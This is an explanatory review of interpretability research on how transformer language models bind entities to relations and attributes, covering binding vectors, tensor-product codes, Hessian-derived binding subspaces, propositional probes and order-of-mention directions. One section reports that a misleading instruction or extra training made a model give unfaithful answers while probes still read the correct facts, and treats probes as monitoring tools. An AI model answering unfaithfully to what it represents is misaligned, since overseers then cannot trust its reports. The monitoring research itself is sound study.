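# How language models bind entities to relations: subspaces and grids of cells in their internal representations

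## What binding is and how it is looked for inside a language model

A language model is a neural network that takes in a text and predicts how it continues. To predict well, it often has to track which things in the text belong together. *Mixing Mechanisms* (Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger, 2025) gives the example sentence "Pete loves jam and Ann loves pie". The right answer to "Who loves pie?" is then Ann, and a model can give it reliably only if something in its internal state ties Ann to pie and Pete to jam. Researchers call this tie binding. Psychologists and neuroscientists use the same word for an older puzzle, how the brain joins an object's colour and shape without mixing them up with those of the object next to it.

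### The boot, the radio and the chair

Love of jam is a single relation. Binding becomes more demanding when each thing has several properties of the same kind. Dai, Heinzerling and Inui (2026), in *Cell-Based Representation of Relational Binding in Language Models*, built texts in which three products each have four different links to a country. One of these texts is about a boot, a radio and a chair, and it contains twelve facts:

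| | Boot | Radio | Chair |
|---|---|---|---|
| **manufactured in** | Mexico | Japan | Sweden |
| **designed in** | Jordan | Brazil | Argentina |
| **exported to** | Turkey | France | Australia |
| **banned in** | India | Canada | Spain |

The model receives these facts as prose. The products are the entities, the row headings are the relations and the countries are the attributes.

Suppose the model is asked where the radio was designed, but has kept only an unordered list of the words in the text. The list would include "radio", "designed" and "Brazil", but also "Jordan" and "Argentina", and nothing in it would show that Brazil is the answer. There are 479,001,600 ways (12 factorial) to assign twelve countries to twelve slots, and all of the resulting texts give the same list.

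Turning the words into vectors (lists of numbers) does not help by itself. Much work on neural networks treats an internal state as a sum of vectors, one for each feature present. Wattenberg and Viégas (2024) point out in *Relational Composition in Neural Networks* that a sum does not depend on the order of its terms, so a duck perched on a capybara would get the same vector as a capybara perched on a duck. Likewise, swapping Brazil and Jordan in the boot text leaves the sum of the word vectors unchanged.

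A partial binding is not enough either, because answering the question requires both the relation and the product. If the model has tied Brazil to the radio but not to a relation, four countries remain possible answers. If it has tied Brazil to design but not to a product, three remain.

Binding of this sort differs from the factual knowledge that a model picks up in training. In *How Do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, Feng and Steinhardt (2023) use a text in which Alice lives in the capital of France and Bob in the capital of Thailand, and ask for Bob's city. To answer Bangkok, the model needs both the fact that Bangkok is the capital of Thailand and the link between Bob and Thailand, which holds only in this text. The fact comes from training and is stored in the weights, the numbers that training fixes. The weights are the same for every text, so the link must be in the activations,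 the numbers that the network computes afresh for each input. The boot text requires almost no knowledge from the weights beyond ordinary English, since Dai and colleagues took the products and countries from word lists and paired them arbitrarily.

### Where a transformer could keep the record

The language models in these experiments are transformers, which split text into tokens (words or pieces of words), give each token a vector, and pass the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer computes an update for every token and adds it to that token's vector. The running total at one token is called the residual stream, and an activation is its value at a particular layer. Llama3-8B-Instruct, one of the two models that Dai and colleagues examined, has 32 layers, and each of its activations is a list of 4,096 numbers.

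Attention is the part of a layer that carries information from one token to another. At each position, it computes a weight for each of the other available positions and copies in a weighted mixture of their information. In these models, a token can take in information from earlier tokens but not from later ones.

When the model processes "radio", it has not yet processed "Brazil", so the activation at "radio" cannot contain the answer. By the time the model reaches "Brazil", attention can have copied some trace of both "radio" and "designed" onto that token. When a question comes later, attention at the question's last token can retrieve the country whose trace matches. The country tokens and the end of the question are therefore natural places to look for a record of binding.

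### Reading an activation

Researchers can't see a binding by looking at the 4,096 numbers in an activation, so they train a probe, a small model that takes the activation and predicts one property of the token. A linear probe computes a weighted sum of the numbers and adds a constant: ŷ = w·h + b, where ŷ is the prediction, h the activation, w the weights and b the constant. Researchers adjust w and b on many examples to bring ŷ as close as possible to the known label y.

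For the boot text, the labels can be order numbers. Dai and colleagues number both the entities and the relations in the order the text introduces them. The radio is entity 2 and "designed in" is relation 2, so Brazil has the label (2, 2) and France has the label (2, 3).

R² measures how well the guesses fit:

R² = 1 − Σ(y − ŷ)² / Σ(y − ȳ)²

Here ȳ is the average label. If the labels are 1, 2 and 3 and the probe returns 1.1, 2.0 and 2.9, the squared errors add up to 0.02 and the labels' squared distances from their average add up to 2, so R² is 1 − 0.02/2 = 0.99. A probe that always returns the average label gets an R² of 0, and a bad probe can score below 0 on data it was not trained on.

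A linear probe has a simple geometric interpretation. Suppose each activation has two numbers instead of 4,096, and the relation index lies along the direction u = (0.6, 0.8), which has length 1. Let the activation at "Brazil" be h = (2, 1).

- The coordinate of h along u is 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 = 2. That is the relation index, "designed in".
- The projection of h onto u is the part of h that lies along this direction: 2 × (0.6, 0.8) = (1.2, 1.6).
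- What remains is (2, 1) − (1.2, 1.6) = (0.8, −0.6). It is at right angles to u and could hold something else, for instance which country it is.
- Adding u once gives (2.6, 1.8). The coordinate along u is now 3, "exported to", and the remainder is still (0.8, −0.6).

In a real model, researchers have to estimate the direction u from the data. If several directions matter, they span a subspace, and projecting onto that subspace keeps one coordinate for each direction.

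Principal component analysis (PCA) ignores the labels and finds the unit direction w along which the activations vary most (the largest Var(w·h)), then the next such direction at right angles to it, and so on. Partial least squares (PLS) finds directions along which the activations vary together with the labels, which for a single label means the largest Cov(w·h, y). The two methods can give completely different directions. Suppose that in the example the relation index runs from 1 to 4 along u, while differences between countries spread the activations from −10 to 10 along the remaining direction. The first PCA direction is then the one for countries, which is useless for reading the relation. If every country appears equally often under every relation, countries and labels do not covary, and the first PLS direction is u. PCA can still serve as a check. If a regression on a handful of PCA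 directions also recovers the labels, the index accounts for a good deal of the variation in the activations, and the result depends less on using the labels to choose the directions.

Unlike PCA, PLS and other supervised probes can use their thousands of adjustable weights to fit chance patterns in the sample. To control for this, Dai and colleagues also fitted the same kinds of regression to random labels. Only the gap between the R² for true labels and the R² for random labels counts as evidence of a code.

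### Readable is not the same as used

Even a perfect R² on fresh texts does not show that the model uses what the probe reads. One reason is that a label can coincide with some other feature of the text. In the plain version of the boot text, each sentence mentions the country of design second, so a probe that returns "relation 2" may be detecting either the relation or the second position in the sentence. The R² is the same in both cases.

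The transformer architecture gives another reason why the best vector for predicting a behaviour may not be the best one for changing it. Wattenberg and Viégas consider a layer that only adds to each token's vector a transformed copy of the previous token's vector, giving tᵢ + A·tᵢ₋₁ at position i, where A is a fixed matrix. A feature that had one direction, v, now has two directions, v where the token itself has the feature and Av where the previous token has it. A probe trained at one position could find Av and predict the model's behaviour very well, even if the later layers rely mostly on v. Subtracting Av would then do little to change the behaviour. Wattenberg and Viégas call this analysis speculative, but they cite four earlier works in which the best vector for predicting a behaviour differed from the best vector for changing it.

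So researchers intervene. They change an activation while the model is running and see whether the output changes in the way that their hypothesis predicts. The basic form is patching, which Feng and Steinhardt carry out in four steps. Applied to the boot text, it would go like this:

1. Run the model on the original text and store all activations.
2. Run it on a second text in which the radio's design comes from, say, Egypt.
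3. Replace the stored activations at "Brazil" with those at "Egypt" from the second run, and leave everything else alone.
4. Ask the model where the radio was designed.

If the answer is still Brazil, the activations at that token played no part. If the answer changes to Egypt and the boot's country of design is still Jordan, that one token carried both the country and its link to the radio's design. Feng and Steinhardt also freeze the activations of the later tokens in the text, which would otherwise change in response to the patch and make it unclear which token had made the difference.

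Replacing a whole activation shows that the information is somewhere in it. To test one direction or subspace, researchers shift the activation along that direction only, which is called steering. The version in Dai and colleagues first takes the average difference, within the subspace, between activations with one index and activations with the next:

s = mean(W·h with index j+1) − mean(W·h with index j)

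and then adds it to an activation: h* = h + α·Wᵀs. W is the matrix that projects onto the subspace, Wᵀ carries the result back into the full activation space, and α sets the strength. In the two-number example W is just u, s is 1, and with α = 1 the formula gives the step from (2, 1) to (2.6, 1.8). If the model uses this direction, Brazil should now become a less likely answer to the question about the radio's design and a more likely one to the question about its export. The usual measure is the logit, the score that the model gives to each possible next token before it turns the scores into probabilities.

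Any large enough shift in a network's activations can disrupt it, so a drop in accuracy afterward proves little by itself. The standard control is to repeat the intervention with a shift of the same size in a random direction. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, a random direction is nearly at right angles to any given one, with a typical overlap of 1/√4096, or about 1.6 percent. The random shift therefore changes the activation by the same amount but barely affects the suspected code. When Feng and Steinhardt ran this control for two-person texts, the vectors they had found switched the model's answers, while random vectors of the same length had no effect.

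The control is useful but not very strict, since random directions will also miss most of the other things the model relies on. Passing it shows that the chosen subspace matters more than an arbitrary one. An intervention that changes the answer from "Brazil" to "France" as intended is much better evidence than one that just makes a right answer wrong, because far fewer interventions would produce a particular answer than would cause an error.

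### Products or tags

A theory of what such a code should look like long predates large language models. In 1988 Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn argued that neural networks were unfit in principle to represent structured thoughts, and the cognitive scientist Paul Smolensky set out to answer them. His *Analysis of distributed representation of constituent structure in connectionist systems* starts from the crudest solution, which is to reserve one unit of the network for every possible element in every possible position. For the boot text, that takes 144 units (twelve countries times twelve slots), of which 132 are idle at any time. This scheme also loses similarity, since the representation of a country in one slot has nothing in common with that of the same country in another.

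Smolensky (1990), in *Tensor Product Variable Binding and the Representation of Symbolic Structures*, generalised this. Each slot, which he calls a role, gets a vector r, and each thing that can fill it gets a vector f. Multiplying every number in f by every number in r binds the two and gives their tensor product, f ⊗ r. The sum of these products over all bindings represents the whole structure.

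Suppose the radio was manufactured in Japan and designed in Brazil. Let "manufactured in" be (1, 0) and "designed in" be (0, 1), and let Japan be (1, 3) and Brazil (2, 1). Japan ⊗ manufactured is a matrix with rows (1, 0) and (3, 0), and Brazil ⊗ designed has rows (0, 2) and (0, 1). Their sum has rows (1, 2) and (3, 1). If the two countries were swapped, the rows would be (2, 1) and (1, 3), so the two texts have different codes. Multiplying the original sum by (0, 1), the vector for "designed in", gives (2, 1), which is Brazil. Recovery is exact as long as no role vector is a weighted sum of the others, and twelve such vectors need at least twelve dimensions. With more roles than dimensions, the fillers gradually start to blur into one another.

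A model can also bind by adding a tag, which takes fewer resources. Feng and Steinhardt propose that the activation at an attribute is f(a) + b(k), where f(a) is a vector for the attribute and b(k) is a binding vector for the pair it belongs to. The matching entity has a tag for the same pair, and the model answers a question by finding the attribute whose tag corresponds to the entity's. Wattenberg and Viégas compare this to the shared identifiers that link two records in a database.

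Unlike products, tags lose the binding when all the tagged items are added into one vector, because (Japan + tag 1) + (Brazil + tag 2) equals (Japan + tag 2) + (Brazil + tag 1). Tags therefore work only if each item has its own vector. This condition is easy to satisfy in a transformer, which already has a separate vector for each token.

The price of each code for three entities and four relations depends on how many dimensions the countries take up. Call that number n, and take n = 12 as an example, with one dimension for each country in the text:

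| Code | Dimensions in one vector | With n = 12 | Vectors needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tensor product of entity, relation and country | 3 × 4 × n | 144 | 1 |
| Tag with a separate direction for each of the 12 pairs | n + 12 | 24 | 12 |
| Tag made of an entity part and a relation part | n + 3 + 4 | 19 | 12 |
| Tag with one axis for entity order and one for relation order | n + 2 | 14 | 12 |

The bottom row is the kind of code that Dai and colleagues report, a grid of cells in a plane. These cells are unrelated to the brain's grid cells, which are neurons that fire at places arranged in a lattice. Tags take more numbers in total than the tensor product, 168 (twelve vectors of 14) compared with 144. But each vector is narrower, which matters because a transformer's vectors have a fixed width. If entity, relation and country each had a full vector of 4,096 numbers, their tensor product would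 need about 69 billion numbers.

A network that used products would therefore have to compress them, which seems possible. In *RNNs Implicitly Implement Tensor Product Representations* (2018), McCoy, Linzen, Dunbar and Smolensky fitted such codes to the internal vectors of small recurrent networks that handled digit sequences. If the role and filler vectors have 20 numbers each, their full product has 400. Multiplying them entry by entry gives only 20, which was too few, but multiplying 60-number vectors this way worked roughly as well as the full product.

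Researchers disagree about whether large language models do anything like this. In 2024 Wattenberg and Viégas saw no obvious way to map tensor products onto modern architectures and called the evidence mixed. In *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* (2026), McCoy, Soulos and colleagues reported that compressed tensor products closely approximate the internal vectors of seven language models. Replacing a model's own vectors with these approximations hardly changed its behaviour. They could also edit the approximation so that a model that had read "the clever doctor helped the lawyer" behaved as if the lawyer were the clever one.

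That result is weaker evidence against tags than it may seem. Part of the work concerns the full stop at the end of a list or sentence, where tags alone would fail because a single vector may have to hold many items. At a single country token, a good fit cannot distinguish the two codes, because an additive tag is a special case of a tensor product. If a 1 is appended to both the role vector and the filler vector, their tensor product contains each of them unmultiplied, so a linear compression can produce their sum. McCoy and colleagues also note that a successful fit does not prove that the network holds everything in the fitted structure. Interventions can distinguish the codes. With a tag, the same shift moves Brazil, Japan or Sweden from one slot to another, whereas with a general product the shift depends on the country.

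## Binding vectors and the subspace they span

Feng and Steinhardt tested the idea of tags this way in 2023. They used two families of language models that are now old: LLaMA, from Meta, and Pythia, which is open and was made for research. Most of the results here come from the LLaMA model with 30 billion weights.

The main task is the one with Alice in the capital of France and Bob in the capital of Thailand. Names and countries are single tokens from fixed lists, and the model has to complete a sentence such as "Bob lives in the city of". Feng and Steinhardt generated 100 texts of this form and tested the model on both people in each. They counted an answer as right if the correct capital scored higher than the other one, after correcting for the model's general bias toward whichever country came later. Guessing would give an accuracy of 0.5.

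Written out for names as well as countries, the formula for tags is:

activation at the k-th name = f_E(e) + b_E(k)

activation at the k-th country = f_A(a) + b_A(k)

Here f_E(e) and f_A(a) are the content vectors, and b_E(k) and b_A(k) are the binding vectors. The two binding vectors of a pair can differ, as long as the model can match them. Attention is well suited to matching them because it scores vectors against each other.

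### Moving activations

If the formula is right, activations should be interchangeable between texts. The first country of any text has the tag b_A(1), so it should fit the first name of any other text. Feng and Steinhardt patched a country's activation from a second text into the first, at all layers at once. The model then gave the new country's capital for the person in that pair, and its answer for the other person stayed the same. When they replaced both the name and the country of a pair, a question about the new name led to the new capital. A question about the old name gave roughly equal scores to all the candidates, as it should if nothing in the activations matches that name any longer. (The binding information for a name turned out to be on two tokens, the name and the one after it, so they always patched both.)

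A model could also bind without tags by using token positions, for instance by choosing the first country after the name. To test this, Feng and Steinhardt changed the positions of activations without changing the activations themselves. In LLaMA and Pythia, attention encodes position at every layer by rotating vectors through an angle that depends on the token's position, and nothing about position is added to the residual stream. Researchers can therefore change only the rotation to make the network process an activation as if it were elsewhere in the text.

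Feng and Steinhardt moved the two names past each other step by step until they had traded places, then did the same with the countries. If position carried the binding, the answers should have switched. Moving the names hardly changed the answers, while moving the countries caused a small, gradual drift in favour of whichever country now stood later, no matter whom the question was about. They treat this drift as a bias rather than part of the binding. It affects a country's score equally for both questions, so subtracting the country's average score over the two questions removes it without requiring the right answers.

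This test moves an activation that the model has already computed, so it shows only that the model does not use the tokens' positions to determine the pairing when it answers the question. The binding vector inside the activation could still record that this country was the second one in the text.

### Adding the difference between two tags

To test the addition itself, Feng and Steinhardt needed the binding vectors, or at least the difference between two of them. They took the average activation at the second country over 500 texts and subtracted the average activation at the first country. Any country can appear in either place, so the content vectors roughly cancel, which leaves

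Δ_A = b_A(2) − b_A(1)

They obtained Δ_E for the names in the same way. Adding Δ_A to the first country and subtracting it from the second should exchange their tags, so that the model places Alice in Bangkok and Bob in Paris. The accuracies below measure agreement with the original text, in which Alice lives in Paris:

| Change to the activations | Question about the first person | Question about the second person |
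|---|---|---|
| None | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Exchange the countries' tags | 0.00 | 0.03 |
| Exchange the names' tags | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| Exchange both | 0.97 | 0.99 |
| Same three changes with random vectors of equal length | 0.97 to 0.98 | 1.00 |

Where accuracy is near 0, the model almost always answers with the other person's city. If it had only lost the binding, it would guess and still be right half the time. Exchanging both sets of tags restores the original pairing and the accuracy. This recovery is hard to explain if the added vectors simply damage the activations.

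The result also favours tags over products, because a single average shift worked for all countries. It doesn't rule out products, because if the countries' content vectors have a large part in common, an average shift would capture much of a product's effect too.

Feng and Steinhardt then tested whether the model is limited to a fixed set of tags or can use others. They switched to the 13-billion-weight LLaMA to save computation, and started from a text with two pairs whose tags they had made identical, so that the model could only guess. They then gave each pair a new tag from a plane constructed from the differences between the tags in texts with three pairs. They kept one pair's tag fixed and moved the other's across the plane. Accuracy stayed near 50 percent when the two tags were close together, but the model answered reliably when they were far enough apart, even with tags well outside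 the triangle formed by the three original ones.

Binding vectors therefore seem to occupy a continuous region, a binding subspace, in which the distance between two vectors determines how well the model can tell their pairs apart. Random directions don't work as binding vectors, so the region is only a small part of the activation space.

### How widely the tags apply

With three pairs, the researchers can rotate the tags so that the model should match the first name with the second country, the second with the third, and the third with the first. This worked on most of the tasks they tried, and in both model families it worked better as the models got larger. The small models did not show the code clearly. Feng and Steinhardt speculate that large models may converge on the same way of representing bindings, but two families of similar design, both from 2023, are weak evidence for that.

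They also tested whether tags from one kind of text work in another. They erased the differences between the tags in texts about capitals with three pairs, then added back differences that they had measured in other tasks:

| Where the tag differences came from | Example of the texts | Accuracy on capitals |
|---|---|---|
| Capitals, the same task | Alice lives in the capital city of France | 0.88 |
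| Capitals, with both lists in parallel | Alice and Bob live in the capital cities of France and Thailand respectively | 0.87 |
| Fruits | Alice likes eating the apple | 0.80 |
| Shapes | The square is green | 0.71 |
| Short biographies | About Alice: a sentence on her career | 0.47 |
| Nothing added back | | 0.30 |
| Random directions | | 0.31 |

Guessing gives 0.33 and the practical ceiling is 0.88, so most of the tags carried over very well. The parallel lists matter because they separate binding from sentence structure. All the names come before all the countries, so a tag that only meant "same clause" couldn't match a name to its country. The low figure for biographies is not surprising, because their attributes are whole sentences and the method assumes that an attribute's tag sits on a single token.

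Exchanging tags also affects reasoning that builds on the pairing. In a harder task, the question adds facts, such as that the person living in Paris likes tan, and asks which colour Elizabeth likes. The model has to go from Elizabeth to France, then to Paris, then to tan. The largest LLaMA, with 65 billion weights, was right 73 percent of the time for the first person and 79 percent for the second. Exchanging the tags of either the names or the countries lowered this to between 24 and 28 percent, and exchanging both brought it back to 71 and 77. If exchanging one set of tags always made the model switch between the two candidate answers, 73 percent would become 27, which is close to the measured results.

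Feng and Steinhardt found one task in which a model did not appear to use tags. They gave it two lettered options, such as C for "Negative" and A for "Positive", followed by a film review to classify. LLaMA could not do this, so they used Tulu-13b, a model with further training in following instructions. They prepared a second text with the two letters exchanged and patched in only its activations at the last token of each option word and the white space after it. Those tokens and the order of the options are the same in both texts, so the patch should have made no difference if the model used tags. Instead, it switched the answers almost completely. The option word's activation must therefore contain the letter itself, which Feng and Steinhardt call direct binding. This is possible here because the letter comes before the option word, so attention can copy it forward.

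### Finding the subspace with second derivatives

The averages in these experiments give the differences between two or three particular tags. They don't show how large the binding subspace is, or how the tag on a name relates to the tag on its country. Feng, Russell and Steinhardt (2024), in *Monitoring Latent World States in Language Models with Propositional Probes*, studied both questions in Tulu-2-13b, a version of Meta's Llama 2 trained to follow instructions. The model has 40 layers, and each activation consists of 5,120 numbers.

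They assumed that a single matrix H does the matching, such that b_E(k)ᵀ H b_A(k′) is large when k = k′ and small otherwise. One could fit H to many labelled pairs of activations. The trouble is that the fit would only cover the tags that occur in the training texts. So they estimated H from the way the model itself responds to changes in any direction:

1. Take a text with two people and two countries. Add half of the tag difference to the first name and subtract half from the second, and do the same for the countries. Both names now have the same tag, halfway between the original two, and so do both countries.
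2. Add a vector x to the first name and subtract it from the second. Add a vector y to the first country and subtract it from the second.
3. Ask where each person lives. Let F(x, y) be the probability of the right country, averaged over both questions and 20 texts.
4. Compute how F changes for small x and y.

With x and y at zero, the model can only guess, so F(0, 0) = 0.5. Changing only the names does nothing useful, because both countries still have the same tag. Binding comes back only if x and y fit together. The simplest function that behaves this way is

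F(x, y) = 0.5 + c (u·x)(v·y)

where u is a direction that matters for names, v the matching direction for countries and c a positive constant. Moving along u and v together raises F above 0.5, and so does moving along both backwards. Moving forward along one and backward along the other lowers it, because the first person then matches the second country. The first derivatives are all zero at the starting point, so they contain no information about u and v. The mixed second derivatives do:

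H_ij = ∂²F / ∂x_i ∂y_j = c u_i v_j

This matrix of second derivatives, called the Hessian H, has about 26 million entries. In the example, it is the outer product of two vectors, u and v. In a real model, several pairs of directions may contribute, and the singular value decomposition H = U S Vᵀ separates them. The columns of U are the directions for names, the columns of V are the matching directions for countries, and S contains their strengths. Keeping only the strongest directions gives the binding subspace.

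To test the subspace, Feng and colleagues used texts with three people and swapped the parts of two names' activations that lie within it. If the subspace holds the tags and none of the content, the model should swap those two people's countries and leave the third person's unchanged. The top 50 of 5,120 directions were enough to produce this result. Random subspaces of any size failed, because swapping within those large enough to include the tags also swapped the names.

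The main alternative was distributed alignment search, which trains a subspace by gradient descent until exchanging it produces the desired answers. Both methods were fitted only on texts with two people. In texts with three people, exchanging the trained subspace swapped the tags of the first and second person but failed for the second and third. The Hessian subspace worked for all three combinations. It contained directions the model could use for binding, including some that it does not use in texts with two people.

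Fifty directions is still a generous estimate. For use in a probe, Feng and colleagues turned the subspace into a similarity score between any two tokens s and t:

d(s, t) = h_sᵀ U S² Uᵀ h_t

Here h_s and h_t are the activations at layer 15, and U and S contain only the top 50 directions and strengths. The formula uses the name directions U for both tokens. This choice fits a two-step account of retrieval, which builds on a circuit analysis by Nikhil Prakash and colleagues. In this account, the model retrieves the tag at the person's name around layer 15 and uses it to find the country around layer 30. Feng and colleagues suppose that the two tags of a pair are still the same at layer 15 and diverge in later layers.

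In texts with two people, this score separated the pairs clearly, even when one sentence named both people and then both countries. It also linked "the former" and "the latter" to the right person. With three people, it did not clearly separate the second from the third, although exchanging their tags had worked. This is probably because some of the 50 directions have nothing to do with binding. These directions add noise to a sum, even though an exchange along them is harmless.

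### From single words to whole facts

Feng and colleagues wanted to use the score to read entire facts out of a model, with a tool they call a propositional probe. Each of their texts describes two people, each with a country, a favourite food and an occupation, so there are six facts to recover. The texts draw on lists of 60 names, 16 countries, 41 foods and 14 occupations, which makes 4,260 possible facts. Training a separate probe for every fact would be wasteful, though earlier work had come close to doing that. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes probes by Belinda Li and colleagues that tested whether a statement such as "the chest contains the key" was true, without using the fact that the statement has parts.

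A propositional probe needs only 131 word vectors and the similarity score. It works in three steps:

1. For each word on the lists, take the average activation at layer 20 when the text mentions it, and subtract the average for the whole list. This gives one direction per word.
2. At every token, find the word whose direction best fits the activation. If even the best fit is below a threshold, the token counts as containing no word from that list.
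3. For each country, food or occupation found, choose the name with the highest similarity score and output the two as a fact.

The researchers fitted the word vectors only on plain template sentences. They tested the probes on short stories that GPT-3.5 had written around the same facts, and on Spanish translations of the stories. For comparison, they asked the model about each fact and restricted its answers to the lists.

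They report two measures. Exact match is the share of texts for which the output contains all six correct facts and nothing else. The Jaccard index is the number of facts in both the output and the truth, divided by the number in either. If one of the six facts has the wrong food, the text scores 0 on exact match and 5/7, or 0.71, on the Jaccard index.

| Texts | Model's answers: exact match | Probes: exact match | Model's answers: Jaccard | Probes: Jaccard |
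|---|---|---|---|---|
| Templates | 1.00 | 0.97 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| Stories | 0.93 | 0.55 | 0.98 | 0.90 |
| Stories in Spanish | 0.40 | 0.26 | 0.78 | 0.78 |

On stories, the probes got most facts right but produced a fully correct set only about half the time. Some of the errors came from recognising words rather than binding them. In the Spanish stories, the food probe found the correct set of foods in only 58 percent of texts. The binding step depended heavily on the subspace derived from the Hessian. When Feng and colleagues replaced it with a random one, the Jaccard index on the templates dropped from 0.99 to 0.33, the score for three right and three wrong facts. The 50 directions from distributed alignment search scored only slightly higher, at 0.35.

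### When the model's answers are wrong

Feng and colleagues wanted to use probes for monitoring, since a probe could reveal when a model represents a text correctly but answers questions about it wrongly. They therefore tested cases in which an instruction in the text, additional training or a gender stereotype made the model more likely to answer wrongly.

With the misleading instruction, the Jaccard index of the model's answers fell to about 0.5 for all three kinds of text. The probes scored 0.99, 0.90 and 0.76, almost the same as before. After the additional training, which targeted the Spanish stories, the model's answers scored 0 and the probes 0.68. Feng and colleagues conclude that models often represent a text faithfully even when their answers are not faithful. The evidence for this is good in the case of the instruction but weaker for the additional training. The probes' exact match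 fell from 0.26 to 0.09 after that training, so they rarely recovered a whole text correctly.

The stereotypes also affected the probes, though much less than they affected the answers. Feng and colleagues infer that the bias influences how the model binds a person's gender to their occupation while processing the text, and then influences the answer again later. A probe that reads the binding can bypass only the later effect.

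The probes were also less accurate when a text introduced Alice and Bob and then gave the country of "the latter" before that of "the former". Exact match on these texts was 44 percent, compared with 25 percent for random pairing and 0 for pairing the first name with the first country, so the subspace seems to contain both the actual binding and some information about order. In 78 percent of the failures, the probe had assigned both countries to the same person. Forcing it to give each person one country raised exact match to 76 percent. Putting long phrases between a name and its country made no difference to the probes, and neither did several changes in sentence structure.

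The model itself had similar difficulties. When the text stated that Alice, unlike Bob who lives in Germany, lives in France, the model tended to name Alice as both the first and the second person, so the question-and-answer method failed. The order effect may therefore come from the model's own encoding as well as from the probe.

### One tag, four countries

Later work kept the idea that a model gives the members of a group the same tag and uses it to retrieve one from another. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (2026) credits Feng and Steinhardt with suggesting this first. Their subtract-and-add test is also still used. *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?* (2026), for example, applies it to networks trained from scratch.

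Later work revised the account of what the tags contain and how much of the binding they explain. Feng and Steinhardt described the tags as abstract labels. But they estimated them by subtracting the average representation of the first country from that of the second, so in their main task a label for the pair would be indistinguishable from a record of its order. *Representational Analysis of Binding in Language Models* (2024) argues that Feng and Steinhardt missed the order information, which itself affects binding. Gur-Arieh and colleagues point out that the 2023 tests used only two or three groups and always asked for the last item in a group. They found that with longer lists, models also use mechanisms other than position.

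A code for pairs has a different limitation in the text about the boot, the radio and the chair. If the radio has the tag for entity 2, then Japan, Brazil, France and Canada all get that same tag, because all four belong to the radio. The question of where the radio was designed therefore still has four possible answers.

The propositional probes avoid this problem because each relation in Feng and colleagues' texts has its own kind of attribute. People live in countries, eat foods and work in occupations. Once the probe has tied "Peru" to Bob, the relation follows from the fact that Peru is a country, so the binding code doesn't need to represent it. If the same procedure were applied to the boot text, with probes for products and countries, it could at best tie four countries to each product. It could not distinguish the country that designed the radio from the one that banned it.

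Giving each of the twelve facts its own tag wouldn't solve this by itself. If the text mentions the radio once and then lists its four countries, the activation at "radio" would have to match four different tags. It could do so by containing their sum, but then it would match all four countries equally well. The question would again have to supply the relation in a form that the countries' tags can match.

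Feng and Steinhardt came close to this case in an appendix, using facts with three parts. Carol from Italy likes arts and Samuel from Italy likes swimming, while another Carol and another Samuel, both from Japan, have other hobbies. Finding a hobby requires both the name and the country. But their tests held one of the three parts constant, for instance by making everyone Italian, which left two statements to choose between. Exchanging the tags switched the answers almost perfectly, with accuracy on the original answers at 0.03 or less. A single tag per statement could produce this result, so it can't show whether the model has separate tags for the name and the country.

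Dai and colleagues call the earlier accounts one-dimensional for this reason. For the model to answer the question about the radio's design, Brazil needs a second index besides the one it shares with Japan, France and Canada. It would share this second index with Jordan and Argentina, where the boot and the chair were designed.

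## The order of mention as a direction in activation space

Feng and Steinhardt could move a tag from one pair to the other without knowing what the tag records. Much of the later work on that question uses the box task, which Najoung Kim and Sebastian Schuster introduced in *Entity Tracking in Language Models* (2023). A text lists the contents of seven boxes, then describes one to twelve operations that change what the boxes hold. The model has to state what each box contains at the end.

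*Chain and Causal Attention for Efficient Entity Tracking* (2024) reports that Kim and Schuster tested GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and Flan-T5 without training them on the task, and that only models also trained on computer code tracked entities reliably. *Entity tracking emerges in sub-billion parameter language models and exceeds human performance* (2026) disputes how general this is, reporting that small models do far better on natural stories than on abstract boxes. Earlier results had suggested that a model needs at least 7 billion weights and two trillion tokens of code, or 13 billion weights and 500 billion tokens.

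The researchers who used the task to study binding left out the operations. To answer a question about an untouched box, the model has to copy from the right one of seven places in the initial list, and how it does so is the binding problem. *Code Pretraining Improves Entity Tracking Abilities of Language Models* (2024), by Kim, Schuster and Shubham Toshniwal, nevertheless treats these questions as trivial because the model only has to copy. *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (2026) points out that binding studies deal only with static states, so we can learn little from their results about changing contents.

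### Sorting boxes by order of mention

*Representational Analysis of Binding in Language Models* (Dai, Heinzerling and Inui, 2024) uses texts that each list seven boxes and their contents. One such text begins "The coffee is in Box Z, the stone is in Box M". Each text ends with an unfinished sentence for the model to complete, such as "Box Z contains the". The boxes are the entities and the objects are the attributes. The paper calls the entity index an ordering ID.

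They took the activation at the box's letter in the question, not in the list. The activations from 1,000 texts at one layer form a matrix M, with one row per activation and one column for each of its numbers. PCA factorises the matrix:

M = U Σ Vᵀ

The columns of V are the PCA directions. Dai and colleagues kept the first two and plotted every activation by its two coordinates.

In Llama2-7B, a 32-layer model from Meta, the plot for layer 8 shows the boxes sorted along the first direction by order of mention. Boxes with different letters but the same index lie close together. In the earliest and latest layers, the indices are mixed up. PCA does not use the indices, so order must be one of the main ways in which these activations differ. PLS served as a check. The first direction from either method was enough to predict the index with an R² close to 1.

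They found a similar pattern in Llama3-8B, Qwen1.5-7B, Pythia-6.9B and FLoat-7B, a LLaMA model with further training on arithmetic.

### Moving a box along the list

To test whether the model uses this direction, the authors shifted the activation of the first box along it. With B as the projection matrix, their formula is

h* = h + α·Bᵀ(B·h + β·v)

Here v is the size of a step, β the number of steps and α the strength. For Llama2-7B they chose v = 2.5 and α = 3. Writing c for the coordinate along the first direction makes the effect easier to see:

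c* = c + α(c + βv) = 4c + 7.5β

Each step adds 7.5. The formula also multiplies the original coordinate by four, even with zero steps, so it does more than move the box along the list.

One of their examples has coffee in Box Z, followed by six other objects in other boxes. The question is always what Box Z contains:

| Steps added | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object that many places after the coffee | stone | map | coat | string | watch | meat |
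| Llama2-7B's answer | stone | map | map | string | watch | meat |

The paper gives three such examples with boxes. Of the 18 answers, 15 are exactly as predicted and the other three are off by one place. The paper attributes the misses to the fact that each index occupies a range of positions along the line, so a fixed step can fall short of the next range or pass over it.

These are selected examples, but the averages show the same pattern. An object's logit is highest when the number of steps roughly matches its place in the list, and after three steps the fourth object is the most frequent answer. The pattern also holds for five other relations, in texts where people sell, apply, move, bring or push things.

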